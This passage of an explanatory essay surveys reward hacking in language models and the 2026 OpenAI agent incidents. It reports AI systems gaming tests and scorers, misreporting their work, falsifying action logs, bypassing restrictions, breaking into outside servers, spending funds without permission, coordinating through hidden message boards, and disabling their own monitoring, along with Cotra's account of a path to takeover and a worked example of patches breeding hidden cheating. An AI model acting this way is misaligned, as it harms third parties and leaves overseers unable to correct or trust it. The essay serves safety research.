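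He calls the tendency "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that the model tries to appear to have done well, sometimes at the expense of doing well. He suspects it comes from a jumble of habits that scored well in training, rather than from a coherent hidden goal or deliberate sabotage. He thinks those habits scored well mainly because developers did a poor job of grading work that is hard to check.

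Reward hacking can be both a bug and a sign of misaligned goals, because a flaw in training can shape what a system pursues. Correcting that flaw may not fix a model that has already been trained with it. How much this matters in practice depends on how general the learned habit of cheating is.

| | If the flaw is local | If training has created a general tendency |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks | Models cheat where they meet a familiar loophole or an unclear rule | Models cheat in new ways wherever people cannot easily check the work |
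| Stronger models | Cheating declines as models understand instructions better and can do more tasks honestly | Crude cheating may decline, but the remaining cheats are harder to detect and can do more damage |
| Fixes | Correcting a test or instruction removes the problem for good | Correcting one problem leads to others, or makes them harder to see |

Crude cheating on familiar tests could decline whether reward hacking is a bug or a sign of misaligned goals. Google's Gemini 4 models cheat much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash in Gray Swan's tests, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheats less than Claude Opus 5, but neither improvement shows which explanation is right. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that cheating could do more harm as a model becomes more capable, even if the model cheats no more often.

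In April 2026, Greenblatt gave about a 70 percent chance that within a year the behavior he had seen would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using the models. This forecast was for tasks as demanding for the new models as his had been for the old ones. He gave about a 45 percent chance that the behavior would virtually disappear. But he thought something similar would very likely persist on tasks that are very hard to check, where even experts often disagree about what good work is.

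His evidence comes mostly from his own experience with models that Anthropic has since replaced. He used them on unusually hard and long tasks, and he concedes that in many cases he could not tell misalignment from a lack of ability. Still, standard tests need answers that somebody can check, so they will understate the problem if a model misbehaves mostly on work that is hard to check.

### Does cheating spread to other behavior?

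Çağatan and Zhao (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* that companies and outside testers have found most known cases of reward hacking after the fact, in advanced systems that are impractical to study in controlled experiments. Experiments that deliberately teach a model to cheat can show what else it learns.

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the test program early with a signal that meant success. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks they knew had such loopholes. The model learned to use the loopholes.

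Around the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. It cooperated with fictional criminals, and when researchers asked it to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of runs. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims.

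The researchers tested several remedies. Preventing the model from cheating worked. After ordinary safety training, based on human preferences about chat replies, the model behaved well in conversations like those in the training but still misbehaved as an agent. Safety training on a wider range of situations worked better.

One remedy, which the researchers call inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99 percent of attempts, but its other misbehavior was 75 to 90 percent lower. The researchers' explanation is that a model that cheats without permission learns that it is the kind of system that breaks rules, which leads it to break other rules, and that giving permission prevents it from learning this.

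This result should trouble both sides. It supports the worry that reward hacking can lead to much worse behavior. But models that cheated equally often behaved very differently in other situations, depending on a few words in their training instructions, so how often a model cheats is a poor measure of how misaligned it is in general.

The experiment had an artificial start, since the researchers told the model about the cheats, selected vulnerable tasks and made the loopholes easy to find. A normal training run may contain fewer loopholes. Greenblatt adds that inoculation and similar methods have not got rid of the everyday problems he sees. That is compatible with the Anthropic result, because inoculation is not a way to reduce the cheating itself.

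*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes a simpler experiment with a similar result. Training a model to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm raised its rate of successful cheating from 28 to 78 percent on tasks where the harm was serious. Training only on tasks without oversight raised the rate of cheating from 23 to 50 percent on tasks where cheating required evading oversight. The effect was larger in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, which fits the prediction that stronger models generalize a bad habit more widely. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and the tasks were all invented and similar in structure.

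### Corrections that generalize, and cheats that spread

Good behavior can generalize too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic looked for training that would stop older Claude models from misbehaving in a test of fictional dilemmas. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its test scores, but not its results on separate audits of its behavior.

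A less direct method worked better. The researchers trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, rather than to resolve dilemmas of its own, and its misbehavior on the test fell to about zero. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

This is good evidence against the view that any correction only teaches a model to hide. It also shows how easily a developer could fool itself. One that used the direct method and looked only at the test would have seen a large improvement, and would have needed the audits to learn that the improvement was narrow.

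The dilemmas tested one kind of misbehavior, so success on them does not show that the method would stop a coding agent from tampering with tests. Training on programming tasks keeps rewarding tampering as long as the loopholes remain, so ethics training has to counteract that reward.

A model that rarely cheats alone may cheat when it works with other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When Vaid told them that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

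Rejecting the cheat did little to stop agents from cheating. In experiments that changed only the label on a cheat, most agents copied it even when it was labeled "rejected". After an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34 percent of agents still cheated.

Agents also kept cheating when Vaid gave them a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

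These results could support the view that reward hacking is an engineering bug, since the agents seem to have picked up cheating from the work they saw instead of pursuing a fixed aim of their own. A company could then respond by keeping rejected work out of the shared record. But the results also make a low cheating rate less reassuring. A model that cheats in 1 percent of runs when working alone will sooner or later produce a cheat in a team of hundreds, and the others may copy it. If each of 256 agents independently had a 1 percent chance of cheating first, the chance that at least one did would be about 92 percent.

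### How a patch can hide the problem

The small coding example can also show how a correction turns open misalignment into hidden misalignment. Suppose the model writes the expected answers into its code in 2 percent of attempts, and in 0.1 percent it also alters the testing program so that every answer counts as correct. Both cheats always earn the point, and honest attempts still pass 40 percent of the time.

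The developer notices the first cheat and adds a detector that catches every case of it and gives those attempts no points. The first cheat disappears at once. The second now competes only with honest attempts, and its ratio to them grows 2.5-fold each round. After ten rounds the model uses the second cheat in about 91 percent of attempts, while the detector reports no cheating. Without the patch, the model would have cheated even more, but mostly in the way the developer knew about, and the second cheat would have made up only about 5 percent of attempts.

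*Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) studies this kind of selection with mathematics and simulations, and argues that safety penalties can favor concealed misbehavior. The model doesn't have to plan any concealment. In the example, the second cheat spreads only because it earns reward and nobody penalizes it.

The outcome occurs only if the model sometimes produces a cheat that the detector misses and that cheat earns more reward than honest work. If the model became good enough to pass honestly every time, the undetected cheat would have no advantage and would stay at 0.1 percent. This is the best reason to expect more capable models to cheat less. However, developers tend to give more capable models harder tasks, which can keep them near the limit of their abilities, where Greenblatt finds misbehavior most common.

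Competition between companies adds another kind of selection. Greenblatt points out that a company chooses among training methods partly by how well the resulting models behave in use. If training keeps rewarding cheats, companies may end up keeping the methods that produce models which cheat in training but behave well where customers can see. A scheming model, one that plays along in order to gain power later, would fit that description, but so would some harmless models, such as one that learned to cheat only in the artificial setting of its training.

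A developer with an improved model has to ask which of these it has. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* doubts the company's favorable account of GPT-6 Astra for this reason. OpenAI released it less than two months after a model with serious reward hacking problems, and would have needed new techniques to fix those problems so quickly. The doubt is reasonable, but it is not evidence that GPT-6 Astra is hiding anything. A later revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concedes part of the point, warning that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The Decoder notes that earlier AISI research also suggests models may become harder to monitor over time.

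To find out whether training removed a tendency or only hid it, the developer could keep some checks out of training and use them only to measure. In the coding example, a second detector that looked for altered test programs would have caught the problem within a few rounds, provided nobody had used it to award points. Kutasov and colleagues used separate audits this way and found that direct training had a narrow effect.

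In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) improved a model's score by repeatedly rewriting its instructions instead of changing the model itself. The resulting instructions described the cheats in plain language, so Biddulph and Carroll could delete those passages. This made the model behave better and kept the legitimate gains. The correction clearly removed the cause of the cheating, because the cause was written in text that people could read. Ordinary reinforcement learning spreads what the model learns across billions of numbers, where nobody can simply delete it.

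### Cotra's argument and the reply to it

The classic account of how reward hacking could end in a takeover is Ajeya Cotra's 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, imagines a company that trains a powerful model, Alex, on many kinds of work, using human ratings as the reward. The company is in a hurry and takes only obvious safety measures, such as penalizing any bad behavior it finds.

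Cotra's argument starts from the fact that human raters sometimes prefer a pleasing falsehood to an unwelcome truth, or a result that looks good to one that is good. In such cases an honest model scores lower than one that does whatever the raters will reward, a strategy Cotra calls "playing the training game". Alex, the model in her scenario, understands people well enough to tell when deceiving them will raise its score. As in Karnofsky's story, penalizing the deceptions that raters catch may only teach Alex to deceive more carefully.

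While people can still correct Alex, it behaves well most of the time because that earns good ratings. Later, many copies of Alex do research and run companies faster than people can follow. If Alex cares about its reward, it can now get more by seizing control of the process that assigns it and making sure nobody takes that control back. If it picked up some other aim in training, control is useful for that too.

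The strength of the pressure she describes depends on how often raters make mistakes. Suppose they reward the wrong answer in 2 percent of cases, so that an honest model scores 98 where the training-game strategy scores 100. By the simple rule in the coding example, a strategy that begins in one attempt in a thousand would need about 340 rounds to reach half of all attempts, compared with eight when honest work passes only 40 percent of the time. Better raters would slow it further, but the pressure never reverses unless someone finds and corrects the raters' mistakes.

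The main reply is that training doesn't select equally among all possible strategies. A model starts with what it has learned from human writing, where honesty and helpfulness are familiar ideas. Being honest may be easier to learn than keeping track of when each rater can be fooled. If the model becomes reliably honest early, it may rarely try the deceptions that would earn more reward, and training can't reinforce behavior the model never tries. On this view, penalizing a model for one lie mostly teaches it not to lie in general.

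Kutasov and colleagues' result supports the reply, because training on advice about other people's dilemmas improved the model's own conduct in situations far from the training examples. Inoculation prompting also supports it, since it limited the damage even when the model cheated almost constantly. Developers also have many chances to fail and learn while the models are weak, and they have a strong commercial motive to fix the problem because customers do not want work that only looks finished.

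Such good generalization seems to depend on choosing the right training, which supports Cotra's view. In both Anthropic studies, the obvious correction had a narrow effect, and researchers learned this because they looked for it. Her claim is about what happens "without specific countermeasures", and these studies describe countermeasures. Those countermeasures weaken the case that takeover is the default result of training only if companies use them, and keep using them on systems whose work people can no longer judge. Greenblatt doubts that commercial pressure, which helps most with faults that customers notice, will fix the ones they miss.

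Her scenario also doesn't require every warning to disappear. An appendix to Greenblatt's essay, written mostly by his colleague Alex Mallen, describes a possible future in which developers have trained AIs to report one another's bad behavior and the reports come in constantly. People would know the situation was frightening but might still have no way to resolve it.

Greenblatt names several such futures. In "Hackistan", the closest to open misalignment, AIs cheat blatantly and in increasingly sophisticated ways, and people can often catch them afterwards but cannot make them stop. In "Lurkville", AIs scheme undetected, so the world looks the same as it would if alignment were easy. At the start of 2025 he thought the world might be heading towards Hackistan. By April 2026 he thought "Slopolis" was more likely around the time AI research becomes fully automated. In Slopolis, very capable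 AIs do poor work and make it look good, especially where experts disagree about what good work would be. He expects that people could notice this at the time, but that AI companies would be biased against noticing.

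## OpenAI's agents in 2026: known breaches, a pause and new releases

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI staff had seen agents break similar rules in May and June, but the work continued. After the break-in, the company locked away the model mainly responsible, paused some of its training and published detailed accounts of what had gone wrong. About six weeks later, it released a more capable model.

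### A long-running model, paused and restored

OpenAI had already taken one model out of use for misbehaving. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and it often kept trying where earlier models had stopped.

In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's internal chat. The public contest it was working on asked for a post on GitHub, and the model spent an hour getting around its restrictions to make one. OpenAI soon closed the post, but six later record-setting entries in the contest cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The leak did no obvious harm, but OpenAI could not undo it. On another task, the model disguised its actions to get past an automatic scanner,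 and told the user about it.

OpenAI paused access. It trained the model to remember its instructions over longer sessions, wrote new tests based on the failures and added a monitor that could halt a session. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. The model still misbehaved in the replays, so OpenAI was relying partly on the monitor to contain it.

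In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised the pause but objected to what came after it. He compared the model to an employee who keeps trying to get around the rules, and said a sensible employer would fire such a person permanently. He thought OpenAI had become better at catching the model but had not removed its tendency to put finishing a task above following instructions. "We have become numb to all this," he wrote, meaning that people now expect models to be misaligned and respond only when this causes a practical problem.

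OpenAI published its account on July 20, the day it found evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

### What people saw and what they decided

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report trace the trouble to training, where agents had tasks they could not complete. On May 12, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in a shared service that supplies software, asking whether another agent had it. Other agents found the note and added their own, so agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart could now exchange messages. By May 26, some were also using the internet without permission.

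| Date | What people saw | Who saw it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | A team inside OpenAI | The activity continued |
| June 27 | Suspicious network activity, which they traced to a hacking test and the message board | OpenAI's on-call staff | Advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | A crashed service, over which agents had gained administrator control | OpenAI's incident responders | Took it offline, revoked credentials and closed known routes; tests resumed on July 7 |
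| July 16 | An AI agent's intrusion, already contained | Hugging Face | Disclosed it publicly; OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer |
| July 19 | Unusual use of internal accounts | OpenAI's security staff | Stopped the hacking tests then running |
| July 20 | Stolen credentials matching those in Hugging Face's investigation | Both companies | OpenAI blocked the test entirely and disclosed its role on July 21 |

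The July 5 repair held for about a day after testing resumed. On July 8, agents regained internet access and built a new message board. Between July 11 and July 13, according to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained credentials and copied four private code repositories. Agents also attacked OpenAI's own network, and by July 19 they had administrator control of a research cluster (a group of linked computers). That activity set off the alert. OpenAI had not noticed the attack on Hugging Face, which had begun eight days earlier.

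The events of June 27 are the clearest example of open misalignment here, because staff correctly identified what the agents were doing and let it continue. The test asked agents to hack, so staff may have seen the network probing as overeager work on the assigned task, much as NASA saw one more foam strike as "in-family", meaning a familiar problem it already understood.

The leaders who handled the July 5 incident repaired the software and restarted tests of the same models. They did not know about the message board or understand what the communication meant. Like the senior officials who approved Challenger's launch, they made their decision without information that people below them had.

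Waiting may also have made the agents' behavior worse. OpenAI had trained the main model behind the attack while the message board and internet access were available. It later found that serious unauthorized communication, such as sharing data, rose sharply during one of that model's training runs. If such behavior earned rewards, each week of delay gave training more time to reinforce it.

The company's two accounts differ slightly on how far it was at fault. OpenAI wrote in its blog post that early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report it wrote that they "could have".

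### OpenAI's explanation

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI identified four patterns behind what happened: rewarded cheating, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

OpenAI's training had rewarded cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no setting for this. The agent took full control of its computer to make the change, and was also rewarded.

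The agents' persistence made this more dangerous. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may have no solution. They were 22 percent of all the tasks but 93 percent of the ones agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also allowed some agents far more reasoning than its customers can buy, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the board.

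The company trains agents to work in teams through an approved tool. It believes some agents carried this behavior over to settings where they were supposed to work alone.

Once the agents could communicate, they adopted each other's aims. One wrote in its reasoning that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorization and went ahead. Others refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

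In the technical report, OpenAI calls this a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". That is hard to accept in full, because the company had trained the main model specifically for persistence and teamwork, and developers will keep giving capable models tasks near or beyond their limits. OpenAI also later reported many more incidents from the same two months.

OpenAI had also switched off most of its usual protections to measure what the models could do. In later experiments, adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and software made attacks on surrounding systems more than 100 times rarer. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But staff had received an alert two weeks before the breach and let the test continue. Under the new rules, they are expected to pause the activity behind the most serious alerts unless they can establish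 within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule addresses the June 27 failure more directly than a better detector would.

### What outside investigators found

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

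The investigators also found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI (2026) had first said that the agents were after the test's solutions. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had already worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had found the flag in the intended way. OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

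Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a number, gave hundreds of assignments to others. Many agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack quickly joined in. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that a handful considered alerting a human but none did.

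At least 20 percent of the agents studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. The trials were small, and whenever agents gave a reason, it was to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. But staff read the same records, so misbehavior they had seen for weeks was becoming harder to see, even though no agent had set out to deceive them.

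The investigation had serious limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at July 7 to July 13. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. The public therefore has little besides OpenAI's account of the decisions in late May, on June 27 and on July 5. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. Those instructions would help show how clearly it had told them what was off limits.

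OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report, though the investigators wrote that it removed nothing important beyond what they noted. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They also acknowledged that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of their editing.

They had over a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI. One of the models they used was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have noticed any.

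### How close was this to a takeover?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote the 2022 essay on how reward hacking could end in a takeover. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The remark spread widely and is easy to misread as a probability.

Cotra was describing the distance from the typical reward hack publicly known six months earlier to a takeover that begins inside an AI company. In the typical hack, a single agent edited a test or opened an answer file. She considered how many agents took part, how well they cooperated, how ambitious and long-lasting their aims were, and how much they deceived.

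On August 30 she explained that another jump of this kind could lead agents to try hard to maintain a "rogue deployment", meaning copies that keep running inside the company secretly and without permission. She expected leading agents to be capable of this within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. They might then recruit newer models and weaken the company's security. As staff handed over more of their work, the group could come to control the company and its future models, which governments and armies might by then depend on too. She was not predicting a takeover within six months.

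The "50 percent" has no exact meaning because nobody can say how hard the remaining steps are. The agents got this far with most protections off and nobody searching for them. To go further, they would have to survive a determined search, and OpenAI shut down most of the activity within days of the July 19 alert. Gaining hard power outside the company would be a separate problem. Two data points six months apart are also weak evidence of how fast a trend is moving.

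However, the agents got this far without making much effort to hide from people. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues, according to Platformer, that public evidence does not rule out hidden copies inside OpenAI after July 12, though he doubts there were any. The outside investigators did not examine that period. Cotra says a later group could learn to hide from people with much the same skills these agents used on the scorer. On the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, she said this "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get".

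### The pause

OpenAI shut down almost all work with the main model and related models by July 23. It stopped their remaining training and use on July 25, and on July 29 shut down one more version that it had missed. It also encrypted the main model and restricted researchers' access to it. That model was a research prototype that OpenAI had never planned to sell, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the attack, stayed on the market. OpenAI defends this by saying that the customers' version runs with the protections that were missing from the test.

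On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It had also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would need about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models use.

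This was the first time OpenAI had paused AI development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But it is unclear how much misalignment contributed to the decision. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had also found that an upcoming model, Astra, might be able to attack well-protected computer systems without human guidance. OpenAI had committed in its own policy to pausing development at that level of ability, and the commitment would have applied even to a perfectly obedient model.

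Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, did not pause. It had promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but weakened that promise in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In August, Anthropic said that its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both companies were slowing some work but neither was stopping.

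OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records that the company restarted the large run on August 28. That was ten days after it announced the hold and 38 days after it disclosed its part in the attack. It kept some smaller experiments on hold and presented GPT-6 Astra in early September.

### Was Astra better aligned?

OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model so far. Its main evidence came from tests modeled on the July attack. Researchers gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks along with a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. In a separate test, when an automatic reviewer refused to let Astra take an action, it never tried to get around the refusal. The Rundown AI puts Sol's rate of unauthorized activity at about 48 percent and argues that such results support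 a claim about one evaluation but leave broader questions open.

The difference is too large to dismiss, but a score of zero is weaker evidence than it seems. If OpenAI ran 100 such tests, that score would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. At that rate, 10,000 agents could make 300 attempts, and the July tests involved tens of thousands of agents. Astra's training had also targeted respect for security restrictions, and the tests were based on an incident that OpenAI had just studied closely. The experiments on training against known tests showed that success on such tests may not carry over to other situations.

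OpenAI stressed that Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face, which is true of the model it released. But according to the technical report, a different model from the Astra family regained administrator access to OpenAI's systems on July 19, using material that earlier agents had left behind. That model's later training differed from the released model's, which may explain why the two behaved differently.

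In September, Forlini (2026) reported in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* on OpenAI's training of a later version of Astra. In 27 cases, the model left notes telling its future self to ignore its normal constraints and feel no duty to be subservient. An OpenAI researcher called this relatively infrequent but worrying.

### More incidents and another pause

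OpenAI's scheme for reporting misalignment is voluntary, and it began only after outsiders revealed that the company's agents had used a German wiki as a message board. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 reports, most of them about events in May or June.

Forlini describes several of the breaches. One agent repeatedly questioned whether it was ethical to bypass the controls on a government website, then downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data anyway. An automatic grader marked some of the resulting answers correct, so training may have rewarded the breach. Another agent spent cryptocurrency from a wallet it had no permission to use, reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". On October 6, a model that OpenAI used as a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports of its own findings.

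In June, an agent researching spending on medicines got past restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Australian authorities did not learn of it until September. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that the confirmed unauthorized access was limited to that portal. According to Information Age, the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

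By September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations about possible misaligned activity, though a notice did not necessarily mean that an agent had broken in. It was spending over $500,000 a day to search its old records for more cases. The run of disclosures therefore partly reflects better detection, and a growing list of incidents from May and June does not mean that agents were behaving worse in October.

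However, incidents continued after the reforms. TechSpot reported that by early October, OpenAI had again paused training of its most powerful models after another containment failure. It had also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* reported that on October 20, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

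These cases may be more troubling than the data theft, because the August reforms depend heavily on monitoring. When an agent switches off a monitor, people can't see what it is doing, whether or not it meant to hide its actions.

In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. OpenAI reported that the models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. In two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, which makes good results on such tests harder to trust.

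### Heeded or ignored?

OpenAI can fairly claim to have heeded the warning. It called the incident a "warning shot", gave up a model, delayed its most important training and put a large share of its computing power into monitoring. It also invited outsiders to investigate and published embarrassing details that no regulator had required. Mowshowitz made his remark about numbness before the company disclosed the attack. He wrote that the August measures were "not mere cheap talk" if OpenAI kept to them, but he still thought the company was treating a deep problem as practical engineering.

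He is right about the weeks before July 19. A team saw forbidden communication in May, on-call staff let a test continue in June, and in July the company restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. Numbness describes this better than greed, since stopping one test would have been a minor setback compared with what followed.

OpenAI reacted much more strongly after July 19. By then there was an outside victim, and agents had reached deep into the company's own network. Senior leaders also learned the full story at about this time, so it is unclear from the record whether the company acts only when misalignment hurts somebody else, or whether the message board alone would have led them to act. They paused again in the autumn, which is some evidence that they had become quicker to stop.

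The warning did not reverse the expansion of AI use. OpenAI's pauses lasted weeks, and it released stronger models after the first and again by November. A careful company would behave this way if the new safeguards worked. But if they mainly catch the kinds of misbehavior OpenAI already knows about, the pauses were repairs like the one on July 5 that took longer and cost more.

### Anthropic and the models that stay inside

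OpenAI's record looks bad partly because OpenAI published it. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

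The two METR exercises do not rank the companies. At OpenAI, the investigators studied how agents had behaved in one known attack, while at Anthropic, METR judged an argument about overall risk. But the review weakens Anthropic's statement in August that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Any safety that comes from models' limited ability will also disappear as they improve. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, was more cautious than his company. Platformer quotes him as saying that no lab had a robust solution, and that the right response was to act as if the attack "had happened to us".

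By November, concern had shifted to unreleased models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside both companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released, and that these models had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared executives would choose profits over safety.

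The sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a small share of either workforce. Still, their fears come close to the highest degree of openness, where people recognize the danger. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and pointed to a recent delay in training.

One idea under discussion is to keep the most powerful models inside the companies, away from criminals and careless customers. This would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of it. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A company that used its best model only for its own research would still be deploying it, and fewer outsiders would be able to notice what the model did.

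## Cases in which a system was stopped

People sometimes stop a system that misbehaves. Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day, and OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026. Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor expect this to be the usual outcome. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that markets and regulators keep unreliable AI away from important work. If they are right, the third claim of the open misalignment scenario is usually false, because people would respond to visible misbehavior by giving the system less to do.

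### Why a misbehaving system might never reach important work

Organizations usually try a new system on minor tasks before they trust it with major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine telling a robot to get paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it rather than put it in charge of a factory.

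Screening systems with trial tasks works well against common faults. A system that fails in 1 percent of tasks has about a 95 percent chance of failing at least once in 300 trial tasks. For a system that fails once in 100,000 tasks, that chance is 0.3 percent. Open misalignment involves faults people have already seen, so it should be easier to screen out than hidden misalignment.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that competition can make companies neglect safety, as it did among steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers, who could leave workers and customers to bear the cost of accidents. Inspections, legal liability and labeling ended those races by making the companies pay. Narayanan and Kapoor also see little reason for countries to race to deploy AI carelessly, since accidents with unsafe AI mostly happen in the country that deploys it. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but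 not nuclear power stations, and fear of accidents held the nuclear power industry back.

The essay admits some exceptions. Social media companies kept using harmful recommendation algorithms, partly because it is hard to trace a particular harm to an algorithm. A very large company might also do irreparable damage before it went out of business. The essay leaves out military AI, which is a large omission because Grok went from praising Hitler to helping choose targets in a war in less than a year.

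Screening can fail in civilian life too. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the tool to explain why hospitals adopt complex AI slowly, but hospitals were already using it on patients when its failure was discovered.

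Critics also question the comparison with earlier technologies. *AI is not normal technology* argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, that doesn't mean AI will keep behaving like electricity or the internet.

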